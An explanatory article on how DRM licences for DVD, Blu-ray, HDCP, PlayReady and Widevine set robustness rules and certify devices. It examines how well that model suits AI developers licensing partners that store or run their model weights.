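# DRM robustness rules and certification as a model for licensing partners that hold AI model weights

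## What is a DRM licence, and why compare it with sharing AI model weights?

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that encrypts films, music and other media and lets only approved devices decrypt them, under set conditions. A DRM licence is the approval contract between the body that owns or administers the technology (the licensor) and a company that wants to build it into a product (the licensee). The licensee gets secret keys, confidential specifications and the right to use the patents. In return, it accepts rules on what its products may do with a film and how hard their protections must be to defeat. Film studios, electronics makers and computer firms negotiated such a contract for the DVD in the 1990s, and similar contracts now cover Blu-ray players, televisions, phones and streaming services.

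AI developers face a related problem when another organisation stores or runs their models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a readable copy can run and alter the model. A developer that places weights with a partner depends on that partner's security, much as a studio depends on the firms that build players.

### A film on someone else's machine

Encryption protects a film only until somebody watches it. To show the film, a player has to hold the key and decrypt the video, so the key and the plain video are both inside a machine that the studio neither built nor owns. The machine belongs to the viewer, who may be trying to copy the film. DASH-IF (2024), an industry forum for streaming video, says a DRM system must prevent both disclosure of the content key (the 128-bit number that unlocks the film) and misuse of the decrypted content, for instance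 by screen-recording software. A studio cannot do either by itself, so it relies on whoever designed the player.

In DRM, "licence" can mean the contract between licensor and licensee. Engineers also use the word for the small data file that a streaming server sends to a device, which contains the content key and its conditions, such as an expiry time.

The DVD's history explains why the industry turned to contracts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum & Order* (2009), a ruling on a product called RealDVD, recounts meetings that began in the mid-1990s between film studios, electronics firms and computer firms, which all wanted a single disc format. The studios feared that consumers would make high-quality digital copies, while the other firms wanted protection that would add little to the cost of their products. They settled on the Content Scramble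 System (CSS), which scrambles the film and keeps the disc drive locked until the player has identified itself, in an exchange the court likened to a secret handshake. Studios took in about $12.5 billion from DVD sales in 2007, and by the time of the ruling more than 300 companies had licensed CSS. These companies all used the same scrambling method but could differ in how carefully they built it into their products, and the studios used the licence to control that.

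### Five systems

Each protection system covers one part of a film's delivery to the screen. CSS protects DVDs, and the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), a not-for-profit corporation, licenses it. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protects Blu-ray discs. Its eight founders include Disney, Warner Bros., Sony, Intel and Microsoft, and its licensing body, AACS LA, issues the contract, the *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022).

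HDCP, which Intel developed, covers the cable from the player to the screen. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) describes HDCP's purpose as providing a protected connection that allows display while inhibiting copying. A Blu-ray player typically contains both AACS for the disc and HDCP for the cable, so its maker agrees to at least two sets of rules.

PlayReady is Microsoft's DRM system, and Widevine is Google's. Licensees build PlayReady into chips, devices, apps and the servers that issue keys. Google's *Overview* lists Netflix, Disney+ and YouTube among Widevine's users, and Widevine's *Overview of Technology* gives a figure of five billion devices.

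### From studio to viewer

A studio usually signs an agreement with the licensor rather than with the factory that builds a player. AACS LA and Digital Content Protection both call this a Content Participant Agreement. The DVD licence also gives studios the unusual status of third-party beneficiaries, who can enforce parts of a contract they did not sign. The court in the RealDVD case found that the studios could sue a player maker for breaching its licence with DVD CCA. Film companies also help run this licensor, holding five of the twelve seats on its board. Electronics makers and computer makers hold three each, and one seat is at large.

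The licensor earns rather little from this. DVD CCA is not-for-profit and charges no royalty, and AACS LA describes its annual fee as a way to offset administrative costs. The licensor's members gain a market in which every licensed disc plays on every licensed player.

For chip makers, AACS LA distinguishes a "Licensed Component", such as a chip or circuit board, from a "Licensed Product", the finished player. A component must be unable to decrypt a film by itself, even if someone adds keys to it, and its maker may ordinarily sell it only to other licensees or authorised resellers. DVD CCA's *CSS License Agreement* similarly lets companies supply parts that could expose unprotected video only to other signatories, but lets them supply a finished player that keeps its outputs protected to anyone. DVD CCA's *Content Scramble System (CSS)* tells applicants that a firm needs a licence even to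 receive a CSS-enabled DVD chip. These rules keep the riskier unfinished parts among licensees, and a chip maker that signs gains the other licensees as potential customers.

The device maker turns parts into a product the public can buy. Microsoft's *PlayReady Products, Deliverables and Services* describes a common arrangement in which a chip vendor prepares the PlayReady software for its processor, and the device maker passes that software, with certificates from Microsoft, to a contract manufacturer that builds the device. Three companies may therefore work on one television's security. *Developing SL3000 Products*, Microsoft's guide to the PlayReady level for hardware-protected devices, acknowledges that the device maker may be unable to check some protections deep in the chip. The chip maker must therefore document its own security review and pass the documents on.

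People who watch films at home sign nothing with the licensor; the rules affect them through how their players work. The DVD licence makes an exception for special players for airlines, cruise ships and hotels, which a maker may sell only to buyers who promise by contract to use them for that purpose. The maker must also keep separate sales records and give DVD CCA the buyers' names on request. It must either let film companies enforce the buyers' promises or make all reasonable efforts to enforce them itself. This is the closest the DVD licence comes to a contract with a partner that both buys and operates the equipment.

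Streaming adds another party, the service. A studio can use its contract with the service to set requirements for devices that the service did not make. For example, one clause in Law Insider's *Secure Video Paths Sample Clauses*, a collection of contract wording, commits a streaming service to require that certain new devices detect the hidden watermarks in Blu-ray films.

### Why device makers sign

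Makers sign the licence because they need device keys, the secret values inside licensed products that let them decrypt protected content. Under the HDCP licence, "Device Key Sets are required in order for Licensed Products to operate." Without keys, customers cannot watch a protected film, however good the maker's disc drive and screen are.

That gives the licensor a strong bargaining position. Applicants for a CSS licence could not negotiate any term, and DVD CCA released the technical specifications only after they had signed. RealNetworks, the company behind RealDVD, paid about $30,000 for its CSS licence in 2007. AACS LA's published schedule sets an annual fee of $25,000 for a firm in one product category, plus either ten cents per device or a yearly charge capped at $60,000 for the most common kind of player. These fees are minor for a large manufacturer, and the main burden of the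 licence is designing products to fit the rules.

Makers can also have a reason to do more than the minimum. Microsoft says its SL3000 security level helps companies obtain rights to distribute 4K video and is sufficient for a wide range of content owners, including Hollywood studios with premium films. The licensing burden falls on those who decrypt the content. According to Microsoft's *License to use PlayReady*, device makers and service operators need a licence before they begin development, but a content provider that uses other companies' PlayReady products does not need one to encrypt its films.

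### Two kinds of rule

DRM licences divide their technical demands in two. Compliance rules govern what a product may do with protected content, such as which outputs and copies it may allow. Robustness rules govern how hard it must be to defeat the product's protections. Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules* puts the right to play a film, its expiry date and the limits on outputs under the first heading, and the required strength of protection for each kind of data and function under the second. (AACS LA files its robustness rules as a chapter of its compliance rules, but the distinction is the same.)

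One example of a compliance rule concerns the analogue video sockets on older Blu-ray players, from which a viewer could record the picture unencrypted. From 2014, AACS LA barred its licensees from making or selling players that send protected films to such sockets, with an exception for some recordings.

Robustness rules cover features such as the service menu, a hidden screen that repair staff open with a special sequence on the remote control. AACS LA forbids any menu, switch or button that could turn off the content protections. A player with such a menu might meet every output rule when it left the factory, but an owner who found the sequence online could turn the protections off in a minute. A licence with only compliance rules would therefore restrict only owners who did not try to bypass the protections.

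The same division applies fairly easily to AI. A compliance rule might specify which customers a partner may serve with a model, or whether the partner may train the model further. A robustness rule would specify how hard it must be for an intruder, or one of the partner's own engineers, to copy the weights.

### Model weights and the partners that hold them

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines weights as the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights with a developer's know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some of which can leak in a brief conversation. Because weights are a single digital artefact, stored as data in files, a contract can name them, limit the number of copies and make a particular firm answerable for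 each copy, as it can with the master of a film.

A readable copy is valuable because it gives its holder a trained model without the cost of training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model and says that theft could erase potentially years of a country's technological advantage. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, a competitor with the file can reuse the model, retrain it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost.

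Stolen weights are dangerous because the developer can no longer control how the model is used by refusing requests or closing accounts. Many of the model's built-in restrictions are also part of the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* points out, so someone who holds the weights can try to train those restrictions away. How much harm could follow depends on what the model can do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, though it also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

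Most customers can use a model without receiving its weights. The developer can offer an API, an online interface through which the customer sends a request and receives the model's answer. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it offers API access because this keeps the weights controlled. But if the API runs on a cloud provider's machines, the weights leave the developer's own machines and the provider holds them. *CloakLM* describes models running on rented chips, in shared data centres and at distant sites, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion.

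Other partners want the model installed on their own premises. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reports that RAND lists this as one of five settings in which weights need protection. *AI Security Priorities* mentions that stronger hardware protection could make deployment possible at highly sensitive national security sites. A weight-holding partner is any organisation other than the developer that stores or runs a model's weights on its own premises or machines. Cloud providers, device makers and governments can all be weight-holding partners, though their terms vary considerably.

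### What the comparison has to settle

The proposal for partners that hold AI model weights would borrow the whole DRM system: written rules, tests against those rules, security levels that decide which models a partner may receive, and penalties for breach. It is unclear whether this would make a partner trustworthy enough, and DRM is an imperfect model for sharing weights in ways that affect the licence itself.

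A maker of Blu-ray players gives up control of each player when it sells it, so its DRM licence is mostly about stopping the buyer from tampering with the player. A cloud provider that holds model weights keeps the hardware, so the rules must also restrain its own administrators, and the firm that promises to follow the rules is also the one best placed to break them.

Bargaining power also differs. DVD CCA could present 300 companies with a standard licence and refuse any changes, because each of them needed its keys. An AI developer that depends on a few cloud companies for its computing may need them at least as much as they need its model.

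The standard of protection is another difference. The opening recitals of the DVD licence offer only "reasonable security" for the content of discs. That was sensible for studios, which had large catalogues and new films every year and could lose some titles to copiers and still sell the rest. But a developer can lose an entire model, possibly to a government, through the theft of one readable copy of its weights, and no later update to the licence can recover it.

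## What did the robustness rules demand?

The robustness rules for Blu-ray take up about seven pages of AACS LA's Adopter Agreement. The agreement is dated May 2022, but this part has a revision date of November 2012. The rules apply to every licensed player, drive, copier and recorder as it leaves the maker. They begin with a general duty to build products in a way "clearly designed to effectively frustrate" anyone who tries to modify them and defeat their protections. They also ban some features outright, including hidden service menus, jumpers (small removable links that change how a circuit board behaves) and wires on the board that an owner could cut to switch off a protection.

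AACS LA specifies how strong the remaining protections must be by listing what a player must guard and describing the tools an attacker might use.

### What a player must guard

AACS unlocks a film through a chain of keys. The player uses its device keys to decrypt part of a block of data on the disc, which gives it a media key. It combines the media key with the disc's identifying number to calculate another key, which unlocks the title keys, and the title keys decrypt the film. An attacker who gets any key in the chain can skip the steps before it. An appendix to the rules therefore lists twelve values that a maker must keep secret, including the device keys, media keys and title keys. The list also covers the private keys that a disc drive and a computer's playback software use to identify themselves to each other. The maker must also protect certain confidential algorithms and any intermediate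 value that a player calculates from a listed secret.

Other values may be public but must stay unaltered. A player uses AACS LA's public keys to check that AACS LA signed an item, so an attacker who substituted another key could make the player accept forgeries. The same requirement covers the revocation lists a player stores, which would be useless if an owner could edit them.

AACS LA counts protecting all these values among a product's "core functions". The others are encryption, decryption, authentication, tying an authorised copy to one device, and blocking access to decrypted video while it is still compressed. Compressed video needs this protection because it is small enough to copy and share without losing quality.

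### The ladder of tools

Clause 7.7 sets the strictest standard in the rules for the core functions. An attacker must not be able to defeat them merely by using "Widely Available Tools", such as screwdrivers, clips and soldering irons, or "Specialized Tools" that anyone can buy at a reasonable price. AACS LA's examples of specialized tools are EEPROM readers, which copy the contents of a memory chip; debuggers, which pause a program and display its memory; and decompilers, which turn finished software back into something like its source code. An attacker with professional tools, such as logic analysers and equipment for taking chips apart, may succeed, but "only with difficulty".

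AACS LA excludes two groups of tools from this test. One is circumvention devices, meaning products designed specifically to bypass AACS, such as a program for copying Blu-ray discs. Without this exclusion, a single cracking program could put every player maker in breach, however well each had built its own player. But most people who copy discs use such a program, and its availability for download does not prove that any maker broke the rules. The licensor would have to find out how the program's author got the keys.

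The other exclusion covers professional tools available only under a non-disclosure agreement. A chip designer's internal test equipment would presumably qualify, and a player maker can hardly defend a chip against the firm that designed it. The exclusion would be harder to accept in a licence for AI model weights, because that licence must also restrain a cloud provider's own engineers, who may have such tools.

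Less valuable targets get weaker protection. The protection need only be "difficult" to defeat with widely available or specialised tools when it covers uncompressed video on an internal connection that the owner can reach, or the detector for the hidden audio watermark that marks some films. AACS LA explains that a typical consumer, even with instructions, should not be able to defeat such protection without risking serious damage to the product. For video and sound on their way to unprotected outputs, the maker has to consider only widely available tools.

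### Hardware, software and hybrids

Clause 7.6 sets different duties for protections built in hardware, in software or in a mixture of the two. In hardware, the maker can embed the device keys in silicon or in firmware "that cannot reasonably be read". It must also design the player so that removing, replacing or reprogramming the protective parts carries a serious risk of leaving it unable to play AACS discs. Soldering a component instead of using a socket, or checking the signature on new firmware when the player starts, may be enough.

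Software makers have more to do, because the owner of a computer can inspect and change almost anything on it. They must hide their secrets by some reasonable method, such as encryption or running part of the program in the protected core of the operating system. In every case they must also obfuscate the code, deliberately making it hard to follow. The program must also check whether it has been changed, and stop decrypting films if it has.

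In a hybrid product, the hardware must be as strong as a pure hardware design and the software as strong as a pure software design. A maker therefore cannot use a very secure chip to excuse weak software.

An additional rule covers device keys, and a maker can satisfy it in either of two ways. The maker can use a method clearly designed to prevent people from discovering the keys "solely using electronically distributable means", which would include a program that one person writes and thousands download. This method must tie the keys to a single device and isolate them from ordinary software, for example by using them only inside a secure processor. Alternatively, the maker can use "proactive renewal" and keep replacing the keys in products already in use.

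Under AACS LA's price list, makers on the first route order between 1,000 and 50,000 keys at a time, while those on the renewal route may order no more than ten. Yet one annual fee on the renewal route can cover ten million copies of a program. Many copies must therefore share a key, and replacing keys regularly limits how long a leaked one stays useful.

Unlike the list of tools, the rule about electronic distribution addresses how far an attack can spread. An expert who takes one player apart in a laboratory gets that player's keys, and anyone else would need a laboratory to do the same. Giving priority to limiting spread suits films better than model weights, because a single theft is enough to lose control of the weights.

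### HDCP, PlayReady and 4K discs

The rules for the cable between player and screen use nearly the same test. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement & Addendum* (2024) gives the same examples of tools and the same two exclusions. But it applies the test to all of HDCP's content protection requirements, without AACS's weaker grades for less valuable targets. It is also stricter about connections inside the device. AACS LA allows uncompressed video on a connection that the owner can reach if the maker either reduces the picture to about 520,000 pixels or makes interception reasonably hard. Digital Content Protection bans decrypted video from such connections in screens and repeaters, although its definition of these connections excludes ordinary links between processor and memory. It also requires each device to have its own keys.

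PlayReady's SL3000 level, which Microsoft introduced in April 2015, sets a higher standard. Microsoft distinguishes professional software tools from professional hardware tools and requires products to resist the software tools completely. Products must also use a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose data the rest of the machine cannot read. Software running outside that environment must not be able to discover the device's secrets, no matter what the software costs or who wrote it.

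| Attacker's tools | AACS core functions and HDCP | PlayReady SL3000 device secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Widely available, such as soldering irons | Must fail | Must fail |
| Specialised, such as debuggers | Must fail | Must fail |
| Professional software | May succeed with difficulty | Must fail |
| Professional hardware | May succeed with difficulty | May succeed with difficulty |
| Any software outside the trusted execution environment | No separate rule | Must fail |

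Microsoft also requires products to prevent some attacks that need no particular tool, such as returning the update process to an earlier, weaker version. It is more lenient with other confidential information, which must be completely protected only against widely available tools. For several requirements, it defines difficulty by the same typical consumer as AACS LA, who should be unable to use professional hardware tools without risking serious damage to the product or personal injury. This standard is low because the people who attack chips with professional equipment are not typical consumers. These details come from Microsoft's guide for licensees, and Microsoft's *PlayReady Compliance and Robustness Rules (CR&RRs)* states that the licence documents prevail wherever its guidance differs from them.

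AACS LA wrote a separate licence, AACS2, for 4K discs. In a 2018 filing with the US Copyright Office, it said the film industry had insisted on significantly better protection for 4K films. AACS LA spent two years developing a new system and launched it in September 2015 with its own robustness rules. AACS2 requires an outside certification test and a two-step consultation with an authorised robustness consultant, according to AACS LA's *License AACS*. The consultant's role was new to Blu-ray. Advanced Television's *Farncombe to assess AACS2 security for UHD Blu-ray* (2015) reported the first appointment, of a firm specialising in digital video.

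AACS2 therefore has a stricter process for checking a player's robustness, though this does not establish that AACS LA changed which tools a player must withstand. AACS LA raised its demands when the studios had a new and more valuable product to offer. Older players could not play 4K discs anyway, so their makers did not have to redesign them.

### A player that keeps its key in ordinary memory

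Suppose a company builds a cheap Blu-ray player around a general-purpose processor. Each unit has its own device keys, stored unencrypted in an ordinary memory chip soldered to the circuit board. When the player starts, it copies the keys into main memory, where any program running on the player can read them. The company has signed the firmware and left out service menus, and the player sends video only to permitted outputs.

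The player passes clause 7.3 because it has no switch, menu or wire that turns off a protection. It also passes clause 7.5, which concerns where decrypted video may go. It fails clause 7.4, which requires a design that frustrates attempts to discover the device keys, because anyone who reads the chip can see them.

The player also fails clause 7.4.1, the additional rule for device keys. Anyone who found a way to run their own program on the player could publish the method, and other owners could then extract the keys from their own players without opening the case. The company could cure this failure by choosing proactive renewal, but the player would still fail clause 7.4, the basic duty of secrecy, because AACS LA applies 7.4.1 in addition to that duty.

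The company might argue under clause 7.6 that its key storage counts as hardware, since AACS LA's definition includes firmware that is specific to a product and that the owner can't access through that product. But an attacker can easily read this chip. If the storage counts as software, the company has failed to obfuscate anything. Its soldering helps only with the separate rule about removing and replacing parts.

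Clause 7.7 is the least open to dispute. AACS LA names EEPROM readers as specialised tools, and a hobbyist could use one to copy the keys, so the player fails the clause.

The player would also fail the other two sets of rules. Digital Content Protection's checklist for makers includes searching the device's memory chips for keys with grep, a free text-search utility, and that search would find the player's keys. The player would fail PlayReady's SL3000 level because it has no trusted execution environment. To comply with AACS, the company could encrypt the stored keys with another key unique to each player, and decrypt and use them only inside a secure processor.

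A playback program for an ordinary computer is a harder case. Even if its maker encrypts the stored keys, splits them up during use, obfuscates the code and makes the program check itself for changes, the keys still pass through ordinary memory whenever somebody plays a disc. A skilled person with a debugger could eventually find them. AACS LA lists debuggers as specialised tools, so the program fails clause 7.7 if the clause is read literally.

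The maker would reply that the attacker did not succeed "merely" by using a debugger, because the attack also took weeks of expert work. This reading fits the rest of the agreement better, because AACS LA would have no reason to write detailed rules for software, or to sell keys for millions of copies of a program, if every such program were in breach. But under this reading, skill and time matter as well as tools, and AACS LA gives no measure of either for the core functions.

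### What the wording settles

Defining the standard by an attacker's tools lets a test engineer check a product by buying an EEPROM reader and trying the attack. It also lets manufacturers choose any design that defeats the attack. The company with the unencrypted keys could not defend itself by saying that its competitors did the same or that few customers would open the case.

The phrase "reasonable method" in clause 7.7 is less clear. Makers must implement the core functions "in a reasonable method so that they" cannot be defeated with the listed tools, which could mean either that the protection must actually hold or that makers must take reasonable steps to make it hold. Clause 7.9, on unprotected outputs, favours the first reading. There AACS LA asks only for a method "intended to make such functions difficult to defeat", and it could have written "intended" into clause 7.7 too if it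 had wanted only an honest effort.

Clauses 7.2 and 7.4 are weaker because they depend on whether the maker "clearly designed" the product to frustrate attackers. A maker could meet that test and still lose its keys, so a licensor trying to prove a breach would do better to rely on clause 7.7.

AACS LA also gives no figure for a "reasonable price" and no threshold for "widely available". The text also has errors that remained after the 2012 revision. For example, a note in the appendix refers makers to the clause on watermarks for the rule about disc identifiers, which is in the next clause. These problems create uncertainty for designs like the computer program above, where the maker has made a serious effort but an expert can still get past the protections. The rules are clear enough for designs that are plainly good or plainly bad.

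### When tools get cheaper

A tool's category depends on its price and availability, and both change. AACS LA gives the logic analyser, which records the signals passing between chips, as an example of a professional tool, but hobbyists can now buy simple ones for tens of dollars. If one of these could read a new player's keys, AACS LA could argue that the design fails clause 7.7, even though logic analysers are still listed as professional tools. The standard can therefore become stricter for new designs without anyone amending the contract.

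This may help explain why licensors rewrite their rules so rarely. Digital Content Protection's tool test had the same wording in 2024 as in August 2007. Microsoft's download page, *Robustness Rules for PlayReady Products* (2024), carries text dated October 2017. Specific examples become outdated sooner. Digital Content Protection's 2024 checklist still includes a question about how makers would stop SoftICE, a debugger popular in the 1990s.

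Clause 7.13, "Advance of Technology", covers products already on sale that met the rules when first shipped, but would have failed them if new circumstances had existed when the product was designed. Once the maker has actual notice or actual knowledge of those circumstances, it has 18 months to stop distributing the product. After that, it may distribute only products that meet the rules under the circumstances at that time. The company that stored its keys unencrypted could not claim these 18 months, because its player never met the rules.

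Digital Content Protection allows the same 18 months. Its licence also covers products that ship with HDCP switched off, to be activated by a later update. A maker may keep selling these for up to two years after notice, or longer with special permission, but must stop activating HDCP in them after 18 months.

The delay gives manufacturers time to redesign a circuit board or wait for a new chip. It is generous, since a maker that learned of a serious weakness in January 2027 could ship the same player until July 2028. The clause does not require the maker to look for new attacks, or to recall or repair players it has already sold. A studio can at least withhold future films, but if a cloud provider's protections became inadequate, the model's weights would already be on the provider's machines, and a deadline for ending new deliveries would not protect them.

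It is also unclear whether the release of a cracking program would start the 18 months. Clause 7.7 excludes circumvention devices, so the program alone would not show that a player had fallen below the standard for core functions. The licensor would have a stronger case if it could show that the program's author had extracted the keys with an ordinary debugger. If the author had needed a chip laboratory, the crack would show only that the player could be defeated with difficulty, which the rules had always allowed.

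## How were products certified, and what did a certificate prove?

Makers that sign the AACS agreement promise to follow the rules, and section 3 of the agreement sets up a check on their players. Once that section takes effect, AACS LA bars makers from selling a new player to the public without an "Acknowledgement of Compliance Testing", a certificate based on a set of tests and a questionnaire. Microsoft leaves more of the checking to the makers of PlayReady products. Google itself reviews the test results for Widevine devices, under rules that only licensees can read.

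### From test unit to certificate

The maker starts with a test unit, a single player of the design it wants to sell. It takes the unit to an authorised certification entity, a test body that AACS LA has approved, or the test body comes to the maker's premises. AACS LA supplies the tests in a package called the Test Criteria, which includes a test plan and tools such as test discs. It allows only "objective, reproducible pass/fail tests" in the package, each detailed enough for a maker to run unaided. A tester might play a disc that restricts analogue output and measure the picture leaving the player.

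The maker also answers a yes-or-no questionnaire about how the player implements the rules. The questions can cover robustness matters that a test disc cannot check, such as where the player stores its keys. The test body reviews the answers, but section 3 does not require it to open the player and verify them.

The certificate covers the test unit and every other product that is not "materially different" in how it meets the tests and the questionnaire. In AACS LA's examples, two players with different cases and model numbers count as one design if they implement AACS in the same way. One model number can also cover several designs if the maker buys chips from vendors that each built the protections differently. The agreement does not say who decides whether a change is material. In practice the maker has to judge first, and it has a reason to call the change immaterial if it wants to avoid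 another test.

When a player fails, the test body must tell the maker in writing which requirements the player missed. The maker can correct the player and resubmit it, or demand arbitration against AACS LA within 30 days. A single arbitrator with at least 15 years of relevant experience hears the case in New York and tries to finish within a month. The maker has to prove that its player meets the criteria, and the arbitrator can decide only that question, not whether the test itself is reasonable. The loser pays the arbitration costs. If the maker wins, the player has the same status as one that passed.

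### Makers that test their own players

AACS LA lets a maker run a test itself if the test applied to one of the maker's earlier products, and an authorised test body examined that product and it earned a certificate. The maker sends its results and questionnaire to an authorised test body, which confirms them, runs any remaining tests and issues the certificate. If AACS LA changes a test, the maker has to go back to an outside body for it. The same applies to an entirely new test, unless the maker has already made such an extra visit within the past 18 months, in which case it may run the new test itself.

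Under AACS LA's rules, a maker loses the right to test its own players if its results or answers turn out to have wrongly shown a pass, whether it lied or made an honest mistake. It regains the right only through new testing by an authorised body.

Section 3.4 goes further and lets a player maker become an authorised certification entity and certify its own players. The maker must send the results to AACS LA, which may audit its certificates and revoke its status over material inaccuracies. Pioneer and Sony, an AACS founder, have used this clause or a similar one, and both appear in *AACS ACEs*, AACS LA's list of approved test bodies. AACS LA invites makers to contact any facility on the list, so a rival could in principle give Sony an unreleased player to test.

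### The safe harbour

A certificate also limits the maker's legal risk. Under section 3.3, neither AACS LA nor a film studio can obtain damages or an injunction (a court order to stop selling) over anything the tests covered in a certified player. Suppose a test body passes a player's analogue output, and a studio later finds a disc that makes the player send out a full-quality picture through it. The player breaks the compliance rules, but the studio would probably have no claim, because that output passed the official test.

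The safe harbour covers only what was tested, not what the maker stated in the questionnaire. The cheap player with the unencrypted device keys would probably pass every test that involves playing discs and measuring outputs, and its maker would then be safe from claims about outputs. The maker would still be liable for the key storage unless a test had covered it. If the maker had falsely answered "yes" to a question about protecting the keys, AACS LA could withdraw the whole certificate. AACS LA could also still revoke the player's keys, because the safe harbour blocks only the remedies in section 9, and revocation is in section 10.

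Makers have a good reason to pay for outside testing. A maker that runs a test itself saves the fee but loses the safe harbour for whatever that test covers, so it stays exposed to a lawsuit. However, a maker that is itself a certification entity may test its own players and keep the safe harbour. This exception favours the largest companies, since AACS LA's audit is the only outside control on their certificates.

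Once a player has passed, its maker has less reason to look for faults in the tested features. Looking for them brings no legal protection, and a redesign to fix one might count as a material difference and require another test. If a test misses a fault, the studios bear the loss. This gives AACS LA a reason to write careful tests, but also to leave difficult subjects out, because each new test widens the range of faults that nobody can sue over.

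A maker keeps the safe harbour if an outside test body passes its player by mistake. Players shipped before AACS LA gives notice of the error stay protected permanently. Players shipped later stay protected for a reasonable retesting period, if the maker takes reasonable steps to correct the fault or reduce its effects. After that period, AACS LA may rescind the certificate. These provisions mention only errors by a third-party test body. On a literal reading, AACS LA cannot rescind a certificate that a maker's own laboratory issued through an honest mistake, although it can revoke the laboratory's status.

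A certificate can otherwise be rescinded only for a material misrepresentation in the questionnaire, so a newly discovered attack does not affect it. The maker must still stop selling outdated designs within 18 months. But if the tests covered the feature in question, the safe harbour seems to prevent AACS LA from enforcing that duty through damages or an injunction.

### Did AACS LA bring the requirement into force?

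The agreement sets no start date for certification. AACS LA must notify makers that a certification entity is available, and they then have 30 days to begin testing the players they already sell. Makers may keep shipping those players in the meantime, unless one fails and the maker loses or declines arbitration. After those 30 days, every new design needs a certificate before it goes on sale.

Test bodies have existed for years. BluFocus (2016), a testing company in California, announced its approval to test 4K players and said it had been a certification entity for AACS since 2014. AACS LA lists four entities for ordinary Blu-ray: BluFocus, Eurofins Digital Testing, Pioneer and Sony. All but Eurofins also test 4K players. AACS LA is unlikely to have approved four test bodies without ever sending the notice that makes their work compulsory, so the requirement has very probably applied to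 ordinary players for some time. However, the notice does not seem to be public, and its date is unknown. Blu-ray players first went on sale in 2006, so if BluFocus was among the first entities, makers sold them for about eight years before any outside body had to test one.

For 4K discs, AACS LA expressly requires a test as well as the robustness consultation. When Don Leake, AACS LA's co-manager, welcomed a new consultant, he said that the security of content was vital to the supply of high-quality entertainment, Advanced Television reported. A month later, he welcomed a new test body in an announcement by BluFocus, describing compliance testing as vital to interoperability, so that people can play their discs on different devices. An interoperable player can still be easy to break into, which helps explain why AACS LA created a separate role for security.

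### PlayReady: a reviewed chip and a self-assessed device

Certification at PlayReady's SL3000 level begins with what Microsoft calls an intermediate product, typically a chip platform on which other companies build devices. The platform's maker must give those companies a security review that covers both hardware and firmware. Microsoft allows the maker to conduct the review itself or hire a test house to do it.

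The review follows a checklist of 51 requirements. Some concern simple behaviour, such as whether the platform's hardware identifier stays the same after a restart. Others repeat the SL3000 standards for resisting attack. Microsoft suggests three methods: studying the design, reading the code, and penetration tests, in which testers attack the product. But for 41 of the 51 requirements, the testing procedure column contains only "Etc.", and where the checklist calls for penetration tests, it gives the tools as "XYZ". The checklist is a template that leaves the reviewer to decide how hard to attack the product.

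The maker of the finished device has even more freedom. It must use a conforming platform and meet the SL3000 rules, but it makes the final assessment itself and need not show its tests to anyone. Microsoft calls this "self-certification" in *Integrating PlayReady in Devices*. The maker tests the device against every applicable requirement, fixes what fails and tests again, and may use an outside security firm. It then prepares the device's certificates and private keys and starts manufacturing. The listed steps do not include approval by Microsoft.

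The idea is sensible, because one thorough review of a chip can serve dozens of devices. Microsoft's *Product Overview* presents the process as part of a new "governance model" for content beyond high definition. The weakness is that both companies may assess their own work, and both make money only if the product ships. A television can therefore be sold as an SL3000 device even if nobody outside those two companies has examined it.

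Microsoft relies more on what it can do after certification. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a permanent breach service with its own response team, and says that a compromised PlayReady client can lose access to licences for new files. Content owners can also refuse to serve clients that have not updated recently. Unlike AACS LA, Microsoft does not offer a safe harbour in its guide to SL3000, and a maker that assesses itself has no outside finding to cite in a dispute.

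### Widevine: approval by Google

Google publishes much less about how it approves devices. It shares the details of device and chipset integration only with companies that have a Widevine licence, so outsiders cannot see the tests or the standard for passing them.

Widevine's public pages show who takes part in certification. In *DRM*, an older guide for Android device makers, Google asked them to certify each device with a Widevine test player and send the results to their account manager for approval. Through its Third Party Labs programme, Widevine now also authorises outside companies to run the test plans and submit the results to Widevine for final review. That final review is the main difference from PlayReady, where the device manufacturer makes the final decision.

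The laboratories also help companies develop, upgrade and maintain the devices they test. Irdeto's *Widevine 3PL services* offers customers faster approval and less engineering work, and claims more than 1,000 certified device models. In Advanced Television's *Widevine chooses SmartLabs as 3PL Partner*, an executive of SmartLabs, another laboratory, also expected to help manufacturers reach the market faster. A laboratory that has helped to build a device has a reason to want it to pass. Google's review should reduce this problem, but the public documents do not show whether Google repeats any tests or only reads the laboratory's results.

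The title "Certified Widevine Implementation Partner" applies to people and firms, and does not certify that a particular device is secure. According to Widevine, applicants sign three agreements, including one on confidentiality, attend three days of training in person and score at least 90% in an online exam. The programme, which Widevine describes as optional, covers subjects such as preparing video for streaming and setting business rules.

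Google can also withdraw a device's access after approving it. NAGRA's *CONNECT Player SDK 5 for Android*, a guide for app developers, lists the Pixel C, Nexus 7 and Nexus 9 tablets as revoked by the Widevine server. Google had sold all three under its own brands. PallyCon, which runs DRM for streaming services, told its customers that they could override one kind of revocation and continue to serve the affected devices, but could not override a permanent revocation.

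| | AACS | PlayReady SL3000 | Widevine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | An approved test body, or an experienced maker whose results that body confirms | The chip platform's maker or a test house, then the device maker | The device maker or an authorised laboratory, with final review by Google |
| What they test | One unit, by pass-or-fail tests and a yes-or-no questionnaire | The platform against 51 requirements, then the device against all applicable rules | The device, under test plans that Google does not publish |
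| Who pays | Participants in the licences, through test and administrative fees, but not AACS LA | The makers, including for any test house they hire | Google charges no licence fee; laboratories sell their services |
| How long the result lasts | No expiry date | No expiry date in Microsoft's guide | Not public |
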